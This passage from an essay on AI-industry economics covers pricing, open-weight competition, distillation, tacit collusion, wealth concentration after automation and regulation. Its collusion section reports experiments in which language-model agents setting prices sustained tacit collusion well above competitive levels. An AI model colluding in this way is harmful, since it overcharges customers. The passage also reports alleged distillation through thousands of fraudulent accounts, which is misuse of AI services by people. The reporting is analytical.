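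Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the next-best model is. A developer that stopped improving would keep its profits for perhaps two months, so the industry could stay profitable only if progress never stopped. This is a serious problem if margins come from having a better model. In Cournot's model, however, they come from limited capacity, so firms with equally good models could keep earning them for as long as compute stayed scarce.

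Amodei raised the possibility that if AI models learn to build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy until nobody had a lasting advantage in anything. Using AI to speed up AI research, which could otherwise put one developer far ahead, would then help the others catch up.

### How rivals stay close

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run it, and a company can use it to sell AI services without paying for pre-training. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use of AI models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models. During 2025 the number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open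 models. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a cheap open release can also force down the prices of closed models, even if no customer switches, because customers now have an alternative.

Companies that host the same open-weight model come closer than anyone else in AI to selling the identical products Bertrand assumed, but *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds large price differences among them. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.05). Some cheap hosts matched the best one, and others gave noticeably worse answers. A customer therefore has to test a cheap host before trusting it, which weakens the effect of a price cut.

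Followers can also learn from a leader that publishes nothing. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says a competitor can use distillation to gain capabilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

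Similar accusations followed in September 2026. Three American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since 2024, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, had rejected such claims in June, saying that distillation is a standard technique across the industry and that the Americans wanted to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

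Each side benefits if its version is believed, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped. ByteDance's reported decision to give up copying is a better hint. The Chinese owner of TikTok barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

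Developers could make copying harder by checking customers more strictly, but Toner (2026) told the US Senate that they have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. They can also keep their best model from the public, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query, but they then give up most of the revenue it could earn. Distillation is better suited to catching up with the leading developer than to overtaking it, because somebody has to build the stronger model first.

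People also carry knowledge between developers. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and left partly because he was concerned that OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His departure created a leading competitor, but one case doesn't show how often this happens or how much know-how the average researcher takes with them.

Customers can buy from several developers at once. An application that connects to OpenRouter can use any model on it through the same interface. The routing software picks a host by price or speed and can switch to a fallback model if the preferred one fails. In data from Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their use to a single model, apparently because they were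 trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among suppliers. Even so, a firm that has tested a second model can leave the first more easily because it knows what it would be getting.

### Have models become a commodity?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes further and argues that AI models have become a commodity, with competition from open-weight models driving prices towards marginal cost. Customers can replace one developer's model with another's in an afternoon, whereas moving a company's data out of a cloud provider is slow and expensive. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan also cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less pre-training compute because OpenAI put more work into the later stages of training. Grogan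 expects the profits to go to companies with private data, experience of running AI in demanding settings and their customers' trust.

The evidence on cost is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research and experiments that came before the training run, and GPT-5 is evidence that spending has moved to another stage of training, which doesn't necessarily make a leading model cheap. In March 2026, Grogan also described Meta's commitment to open-weight models as undiminished, but a month later Meta launched its new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights.

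Customers do not treat models as interchangeable either. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but consistently account for less than 30 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter. They also estimate that a host that cuts a model's price by 10 per cent gains only slightly more than 10 per cent in use. Its revenue hardly changes while its costs rise, so the cut reduces its profit. In Bertrand's model, the same cut would win the whole market. The estimate covers short-run responses, and customers may well respond more over several months. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise concludes from the weak response to prices that models are "not yet a commodity".

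The differences between models seem to last even as their overall quality converges. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that more developers are now at the frontier and that use has spread out among them, while each keeps its own strengths and weaknesses. Work by Andrey Fradkin and co-authors, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, finds that new releases rarely take customers from other developers. A new Claude model, for example, mostly replaces older Claude models. This supports the survival of several developers more strongly than the commodity argument would, because firms that sell somewhat different products can keep a margin even if they are not all short of chips.

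Grogan argues that a government with only one capable supplier "would have no leverage" over it, a point that does not depend on models being interchangeable. In February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The next day OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War with very similar restrictions. Grogan sees these events as a deliberate strategy to keep several suppliers and be able to threaten any of them with exclusion. They could also fit a political quarrel with one company, and Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was retaliating against its speech. Whatever the motive, a government that wants a second supplier can pay to keep one in business, and it can run an open-weight model on its own computers without depending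 on any developer.

### When openness helps the incumbent

Openness does not always help rivals. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an incumbent developer, a customer that builds an application on the incumbent's model, and a second developer that enters later. In period 1, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η₁, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. The customer then chooses how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes the application better, so people use it more.

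In period 2 the entrant arrives and the customer picks a supplier. Its cost of building an application of quality Q is

- with the entrant: cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]
- with the incumbent: cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

where c scales the costs and η₂ is the openness of the chosen model in period 2. Both developers then charge the low fee and are as open as they can be, so the choice depends on the first bracket. The incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, makes the entrant's model cheaper to adopt, because the customer can reuse published tools and settings. The customer's experience with the incumbent's model, kQ₁, makes it cheaper to stay, and k measures how much the experience is worth. The customer stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁.

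In one of their illustrations the customer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. Their formulas then give these results for three values of k:

| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer in period 2 | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | stays | 7.9 |
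| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | stays | 9.0 |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. When the value of experience reaches 0.20, the customer is just worth keeping, so the incumbent closes most of its model to make leaving harder. At 0.25, the incumbent does better by cutting the fee, because the customer then uses the model so much that it stays even though the model is nearly fully open. A developer that releases a very open model may therefore expect to lose its customers or be confident of keeping them.

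Forcing the incumbent to be fully open can backfire. In the last row, a fully open incumbent could not keep the customer, so it would return to the high fee. The customer's effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in period 1 and rise from 12.9 to 14.1 in period 2. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. If customers can take their experience to another model, they are harder to keep, and the trap can disappear.

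The model assumes that the developers' underlying AI models are equally capable, and its basic version also assumes that the entrant arrives. It can explain why a customer stays with one of two similar suppliers, but not how the second supplier paid to train its AI model.

### Who pays for the next model

That payment is the weak point in the case for lasting competition. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a developer trains a model only if

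(p − c) × U ≥ F,

where p is the price per unit of use, c the running cost per unit, U the expected use over the model's lifetime (with later use counting for less) and F the training cost. With a training cost of $1.5 billion and a margin of $1 per million tokens, the model has to process 1,500 trillion tokens before it pays for itself. At ten cents it needs ten times as many. If price competition removes the margin altogether, no amount of use is enough.

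The publisher of an open-weight model earns nothing when somebody else runs it, so it has to fund the model some other way. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. OpenAI has released open models while keeping its flagship models closed. Such companies can stop publishing their models, as Meta did with Muse Spark. The models they have already published remain available but soon become outdated.

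*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or to $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Over the same period, the cost of matching the previous frontier by using distillation and an open model would fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. In this scenario, the best closed models become luxury goods, bought by a minority of customers with especially demanding work. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a similar split. Customers who gain little from AI move to cheap open models and those who gain a lot stay with premium ones, so closed developers cut their prices for the customers in between.

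Cheap imitation can even reduce the number of frontier developers. Suppose that in the earlier example an open model of similar quality is available at a price of 20, so no developer can charge more. Customers buy 80 units, and the developers together earn at most 800 before fixed costs. Three developers would get about 267 each and two would get 400 each, so with a fixed cost of 500 each, only one can survive. Its customers would pay at most 20, compared with the 32.5 that three competing firms would have charged. More developers could survive if some customers would pay extra for the best model.

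Competition among developers may also move the profits to their suppliers. In a November 2024 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, Anton Korinek suggested that developers might capture little of the gain from very advanced AI while suppliers of computing power earned large rents. Many developers could then compete for small profits while wealth concentrated among a few owners of chips.

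### Rivals that stop competing

Developers that can each survive may still decide not to compete very hard. If three firms in the example held their combined output to the monopolist's 45 units, each would earn 675 instead of 506. They could do this without an agreement if each expected the others to retaliate when it expanded, which economists call tacit collusion. A firm that doubled its output from 15 to 30 would earn 900 in that period, but only 506 in each later period if the others responded by returning to Cournot competition for good. It would gain 225 at first and then lose 169 per period. The firm does better by holding back if it values income in the next period at least 57 per cent as much as income in this one, which is easy to satisfy when rivals can see a price cut and respond within days.

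Collusion could even increase the number of firms. If four firms split the monopoly profit equally, each would get 506, enough to cover the fourth firm's fixed cost of 500. Customers would then have four suppliers but pay the monopoly price.

AI systems that set prices may make such restraint easier. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models run the firms in simulated Cournot markets. The models sustained tacit collusion, with prices up to 200 per cent above the competitive equilibrium. The collusion broke down when the researchers made a few dominant firms always choose the most profitable response to their rivals' current output. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found prices above the competitive level, in experiments on Bertrand markets where the products were not identical and the models could see a long record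 of past prices, including their rivals'.

The experiments show what pricing software can do in a simple, stable market, but the market for AI models is neither simple nor stable. A developer about to release a much better model has less reason to fear retaliation for cutting its prices. A developer could also undercut its rivals quietly by keeping its price the same and offering faster answers or higher usage limits. Prices would stay high only if the dozens of companies that host open-weight models also kept theirs high, or couldn't serve the customers who left. Where no open model is good enough, a few frontier developers would find it easier to keep prices high, but they might then spend much of the extra profit competing in research.

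## The case that wealth concentrates even if firms compete

Even if competition pushed AI prices down to cost, owners would still earn the ordinary return on machines, buildings and land. Trammell and Patel argue in a December 2025 essay that this return is enough to concentrate wealth. They expect that once machines can fully replace labour, nearly everything will end up with the people who were richest at that point, or their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

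The argument builds on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which held that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing until war or heirs' overspending interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his account will probably hold in the future.

### When capital stops raising wages

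As long as production needs both people and machines, adding machines makes workers more valuable and lowers the return on existing machines, because each worker can use only so many. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. If they all dig new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that their combined income drops and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks.

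Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, but production would not depend on them.

Economists often describe how machines and people combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, a the weight on capital and σ the elasticity of substitution. Under perfect competition, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, as Hear This Idea (2021) explains in a write-up of an interview with Trammell. Capital's share of income is then

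aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r].

No firm in this calculation has any market power. Suppose a is 0.3, the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, and capital then grows sixteenfold while labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share | Return per unit of capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at the start | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.002 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.04 | 1.61 |
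| 2 | 63% | 0.14 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With sixteen times as much capital, the owners earn about an eighth of their former income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, and more than seven times their former income if it is 2. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital halves but cannot fall below 0.09 however much they add, so reinvesting is always profitable. Wages nearly double, even though labour's share of income falls from 70 to 37 per cent. Wages and returns both stay unchanged only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes.

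Piketty thought the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was already above 1, but most estimates put it below. Trammell and Patel also cite the history of growth as evidence that it is below 1. If economies could already keep adding machines without running short of workers, each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, yet the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

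The formula keeps the elasticity fixed, although AI would presumably change it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, instead let AI take over a growing share of tasks. They treat AI as a third input that works like labour but people can build and own like a machine. Adding more AI lowers labour income if AI substitutes easily for people and raises it otherwise. Close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

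### Where a Gini of 0.95 comes from

As capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the distribution of income approaches the distribution of capital. On Trammell and Patel's figures, if every kind of asset became equally productive, the American Gini coefficient for income would therefore rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as the coefficient for wealth.

They expect it to go higher, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Those figures give a Gini of 0.90 even if everyone within each group owns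 the same amount, so the true figure is higher. Ownership of private start-ups is more unequal still.

The case for rising income inequality is stronger than the case for the projected income Gini of 0.95, which only illustrates where this might lead. Trammell and Patel did not calculate that figure from a model. They also had to correct one of their starting points, a wealth Gini they first put at 0.83 based on a UBS report that has since gone offline.

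Inequality could reach record levels well before labour income disappeared. Suppose everyone earned the same wage and capital income had a Gini of 0.9. The Gini for all income would then be 0.9 times capital's share of income. It would match today's American figure of 0.42 if that share were 47 per cent, and South Africa's record of 0.63 if it were 70 per cent.

The same technology can lead to different long-run distributions of wealth, depending on who owns the new capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that lose wages to automation but may gain through their claims on capital and on the rents automation creates.

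### How fortunes pull apart

Suppose a group starts with 10 per cent of all wealth, and its wealth grows at 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 5 per cent. After t years its share is

0.1 × 1.08^t / (0.1 × 1.08^t + 0.9 × 1.05^t),

which is 31 per cent after 50 years, 65 per cent after 100 and 97 per cent after 200.

Differences in saving could produce this gap by themselves. When all income comes from capital, wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the share of income people save. At a return of 10 per cent, wealth grows at 8 per cent for people who save four-fifths of their income and at 5 per cent for people who save half. Trammell and Patel note that richer people have historically saved more, all the way up the income scale. Today the capital built up by saving raises wages and lowers returns, but after full automation it would no longer do so.

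The rich may also earn higher returns. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), lasting differences in returns concentrate wealth at the top, even though capital and labour are gross complements. Wealth can therefore concentrate without full automation, but income follows wealth much more closely when little income comes from work.

Trammell and Patel argue that private companies, whose shares most people cannot buy, explain part of the gap in returns. These companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Many depend on secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. If a few people came to own nearly everything, companies would also have less reason to go public, since everyone else would have little money to invest.

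Trammell sounded less worried about this when Patel interviewed him and Imas in June 2026. Trammell said small investors could already buy into most of the market, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public before long, and AI might reduce the cost of the disclosures public companies must make. If everyone could buy the whole market cheaply, much of the gap in returns would close, but the gap in saving would remain.

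AI investment advisers would make investing talent irrelevant, because everyone with the same budget could buy equally good advice. But advice on investing $1 billion need not cost a thousand times as much as advice on investing $1 million, so richer investors could get better advice by spending the same share of their wealth.

Even if people saved equally and had equal opportunities, their wealth would eventually diverge because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose investors can repeatedly stake part of their wealth on a bet that doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise. If they stake 5 per cent each time, their wealth grows by about 0.9 per cent a round in the long run. Staking 20 per cent gives the highest possible long-run growth, about 2 per cent a round. Staking half makes a typical fortune shrink by about 3 per cent a round, although a few enormous winners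 make average wealth grow by 10 per cent a round.

The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives the 20 per cent stake. According to Trammell and Patel, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. People who start far behind would have to take greater risks to catch up, and most would go bust.

### Heirs and poor countries

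Large fortunes have tended to shrink as heirs spend them. In the example above, the richer group would make almost no relative gain if it lost half its wealth every 25 years. Trammell and Patel expect such losses to become rarer. Family trusts can already support descendants without letting them spend the capital quickly, and AI agents may be better than people at sticking to a plan. Charitable foundations could also grow indefinitely. American law requires them to spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

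Everyone else would lose the usual way to build wealth. Young people now save part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they accumulate raises the next generation's wages. Without significant wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its capital could not earn it back.

Poor countries would face the same difficulty. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if production no longer needed workers, income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person each country started with. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own around half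 of those in South Africa.

In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised poor countries to buy into the AI supply chain early, for example through sovereign wealth funds. Imas described a more hopeful case, in which open-weight models stay six to nine months behind the frontier and firms everywhere can use them. An ordinary index fund would then capture much of the gain, because nearly every successful company would be using AI.

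### Would people still pay for human work?

The argument so far assumes that buyers do not much care whether a person or a machine made something. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson thinks they will care. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did, yet people found new and better-paid work that nobody had imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again, partly because people will still want human performers, artists and partners.

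In *What will be scarce?*, Imas writes that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like restaurants, education and entertainment. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, more spending could go to what Imas calls the relational sector, where the person providing a good or service is part of what customers pay for. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one.

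The effect could in principle be enormous, as Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows with a simple measure of satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but people eventually have enough of them. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

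Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines will also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventions such as cars and smartphones gave people other things to buy. Enjoying human work also takes time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. A passenger who prefers a driverless taxi would not switch to one with a driver even if the ride were free.

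Beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and people will still compete through lawsuits, marketing and armies, where more machines may always help. Finally, some people want more capital however much they have. They save the most, so over time they own a growing share of all wealth, and their spending increasingly determines what the economy produces. Imas replied in Patel's interview that rich industrialists have usually spent their fortunes or given them away, and Patel answered that this was because they died.

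The two economists disagree less than it first appears. Imas predicts only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its current level, and Trammell accepts that a taste for human work will slow the decline. The experiment with prints measures a premium on one product, which is weak evidence of how a much richer society would divide its spending, and Imas acknowledges that the data needed to settle this do not exist. A modest labour share would not prevent record inequality. In the earlier calculation, labour would have to keep at least 30 per cent of income, divided equally, to hold the Gini at or below 0.63. If most of that income went to a few star performers, it would reduce inequality much less.

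### Would the owners keep what they own?

Zvi accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but doubts the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that people remain the main owners of capital and can make sensible decisions in a world of far more capable AI systems, and that courts keep enforcing property claims of any size. Zvi argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, the systems told to seek the highest returns will end up with most of it, and that if the law forbids this, AI systems will find it hard to trade or run businesses. Thompson similarly finds it odd that such powerful AI would remain under human control and the property laws of 2025.

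Trammell and Patel's partial answer is that they set out to explore what follows from Piketty's model and did not try to include every possible effect of AI. The doubt about property is a serious objection to any forecast of whose heirs will be rich in a hundred years, but a weaker objection to the claim that wealth will concentrate. Zvi expects that if a small group of people kept control of advanced AI, they would probably share some of the wealth, but the Gini coefficient would still approach 1. If voters kept control instead, he expects massive redistribution.

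### Who would buy the output?

If most people lost their wages to machines, the machines' owners might lose their customers. Brady (2026) describes the return of this old worry in a viral essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James Van Geelen of the analysis firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. In their scenario, white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of compute grow much richer, a result they call "Ghost GDP". If they are right, extreme concentration of wealth would undermine itself.

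Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models the loss of customers. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, one unit of each. AI makes skills worthless, so every worker earns the same income, l. Each good sells for c₀ and costs its owner only c₁ to make. If the government taxes profits at rate τ and pays everyone an equal basic income, the number of different goods that workers can afford is

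l / [c₀(1 − τ) + c₁τ].

With l = 10, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, workers buy ten goods without a tax and twelve with a tax of 33 per cent. The maker of the twelfth good wants that tax because the product would have no mass market without it. The maker of the fifth good wants no tax. If the owners can lobby with money, the makers of necessities win, because they have more customers and can pay more. Saint-Paul's model therefore does not imply that concentration ends, since owners who sell necessities grow richer while some others lose their businesses.

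Competition can make the loss of demand worse. In a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm that replaces a worker saves s, and the worker's lost spending costs the industry ℓ. With N firms, each bears only ℓ/N of the damage it causes, so it automates a fraction

(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its tasks, where k measures how quickly further automation becomes harder. Their illustrative values make s 70 per cent of the wage and ℓ 35 per cent. If k equals the wage, a monopolist automates 35 per cent of tasks, two firms automate 52.5 per cent each, and ten firms automate 66.5 per cent each. As the number of firms grows further, automation approaches 70 per cent and the firms' combined gain from it falls to zero. Workers lose income and the owners end up no richer.

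This result is about revenue in one industry. In the basic model, each firm produces as much as before and sells it at a lower price, and the owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some excess automation remains when owners do spend part of their income on those products. Whether the whole economy shrinks depends on what the owners do with the rest of their income.

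Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out what a general collapse would require. Output in this model equals spending:

Y = κ / (1 − m),

where κ is the spending people do regardless of income and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 per cent of an extra dollar and owners 20 per cent. When workers receive 60 per cent of income, m is 0.62, and with κ at 38, output is 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, m falls to 0.235. Imas assumes that cheaper goods raise κ only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, so output falls to 52. It would have stayed at 100 if κ had roughly doubled, to 76.5.

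The example also assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas adds investment, it must rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments to make, which machines that can do any job would create. Patel said in the interview that it would be crazy to imagine nobody wanting to build more data centres in a world with human-level AI. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that the largest cloud companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and that falling prices would slow any collapse. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but is unlikely to reduce output.

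Decline can also come more slowly, through saving. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young workers' savings pay for new capital, so lower wages eventually lead to fewer machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

Owners can escape this trap if they save enough themselves, a point Edhan and Hellman call "automation breakaway". Suppose national income is 100, further automation needs 20 of investment a year, and owners save 40 per cent of what they earn. If owners receive 30 per cent of income, they save 12 and need 8 from workers. Once they receive 50 per cent, they save 20 and can fund all of it. They can then keep growing richer by selling machines to one another, without needing ordinary people as savers or customers.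 If the replies to the demand-collapse argument are right, there is less reason to expect concentration to stop by itself.

### Inequality and poverty

Inequality can be extreme without most people being poor. In the compounding example, the slower group's share of wealth falls from 90 to 35 per cent over a century, but its wealth grows more than 130-fold. Trammell does not rule out wages falling to zero, but he thinks they might rise even as labour's share of income approaches zero, because people would still do some things relatively well and could trade with the owners of robots.

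Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had every material thing they wanted. Zvi would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times today's wealth and didn't age, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power. Patel objects to the inequality itself. They disagree about what matters, and someone who shares Zvi's view could accept the entire Gini forecast without being alarmed by the inequality alone.

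Absolute poverty is a separate risk, and it depends on whether people own anything when wages fall. Trammell argued in Patel's interview that even small savings would buy a lot, because AI productive enough to replace most workers would probably also bring high returns or rapidly falling prices. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If their wages disappeared, neither high returns nor cheap goods would help them unless somebody gave them an income.

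## The case for a managed market

Wealth can concentrate even when firms compete, so supporters of a managed market would combine competition with regulation, taxes and some public ownership. This arrangement could last if everyone with the power to end it would be worse off without it. Companies would earn a normal return and know the rules in advance, which they may prefer to the risk of being broken up or seized. The state would keep its revenue and have several suppliers, so no single AI developer could dictate terms to it. The public would receive a share of the gains and vote against anyone who tried to take it away.

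The state also has a strong motive to manage the market, because governments generally tax wages more heavily than capital income. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that as income moves from labour to capital, the American tax system will capture a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. It collects 26 per cent of national income. If the wage share falls to 20 per cent, it collects only 22 per cent, while more people need support.

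Alaska offers some evidence that voters will defend a public dividend, though they can fail to protect it. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. In 2016, however, the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

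### Setting prices

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which spends $10 billion on training and $1 on each unit, has become a monopoly with sales of 10 billion units. A regulator might order it to charge $1, since that is what one more unit costs. The firm would take in $10 billion, spend all of it on running costs and lose everything it had spent on training. No investor who expected this would pay for the next model. The regulator therefore has to allow a price of about $2, or hold the price at $1 and have the state pay a $10 billion subsidy. Investors also need a return, so the price has to be slightly higher, or $2.10 if they want 10 per cent on the training cost.

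The regulator could also split the charge into an access fee and a price per unit. If 100 million customers each paid $100 a year for access and then $1 per unit, the firm would recover its training cost without charging a high price per unit that discourages use. But people who need only a few answers a year might not pay $100 for them.

Regulators of electricity and water usually add up a company's running costs, depreciation and a permitted return on its investment, then set prices that cover the total. The company has little reason to cut costs it can pass on. If the permitted return is higher than its investors require, the company also gains by building more than it needs.

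In AI, a price based on past costs would also go out of date quickly. Training costs fall so fast that, as in the earlier example, a new firm could match the $10 billion model for $1.25 billion after two years. It could then serve the whole market at an average cost of about $1.13. If the regulator kept the price at $2, customers would pay too much, but if it cut the price to $1.13, the first investors might lose money.

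Goldstein and Salib's broader objection is that a regulator that controls price and quality has to decide what a good product is, and even leading researchers disagree about how AI will develop. They think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them forward but can still profit from what they invent. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib might favor doing nothing, at least for now.

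This is a good argument against controlling the prices of the newest models. It is much weaker when a service has stopped changing quickly, and it has little bearing on how to tax the owners.

### Access, separation and mergers

An access rule makes a company serve its competitors on the same terms as its own businesses. It would stop a model provider from giving its own application faster or more reliable service, which is profitable under some conditions in Besanson's model. But equal terms are not enough if the provider can charge everyone too much. Suppose it sells access for 8, an application costs another 3 to make, and the provider sells its own application for 10. An equally efficient rival has costs of 11 and loses money on every sale. The provider's accounts show the same loss on its application, but access costs the provider only 1 to supply, so it earns 6 per sale. A regulator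 therefore has to check that the provider's application would be profitable if it paid the access price.

Separating cloud, model and application businesses removes the motive for mistreating rivals, but it can raise prices. With the demand curve used earlier, P = 100 − Q, and a cost of 10 per unit, a monopolist that owns both the model and the application charges 55 and sells 45 units. If the government splits it into two monopolies, the model developer charges the application maker 55 per unit for access, and the application maker adds its own margin and charges customers 77.5. Sales fall to 22.5 units, and combined profit falls from 2,025 to 1,519.

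If many application makers competed, the price would return to 55. That is no lower than before the split, so the benefit would have to come from better or more varied applications. Strict separation would also prevent some useful competition. For example, barring cloud companies from designing chips would remove Google as a competitor to Nvidia.

Merger control tries to prevent such problems before they arise. In the earlier example with three equal firms, a merger that left two equal firms would raise the HHI from 3,333 to 5,000 and the price from 32.5 to 40. Customers would lose about 478 in consumer surplus, the value they get from the service beyond what they pay for it. The owners would gain about 781, mostly because the industry would pay the fixed cost of 500 twice instead of three times. An authority that wanted the largest total gain would approve this merger, while one that protected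 customers would block it. The choice is partly about distribution, since a merger like this shifts wealth from the people who use AI to the people who own it.

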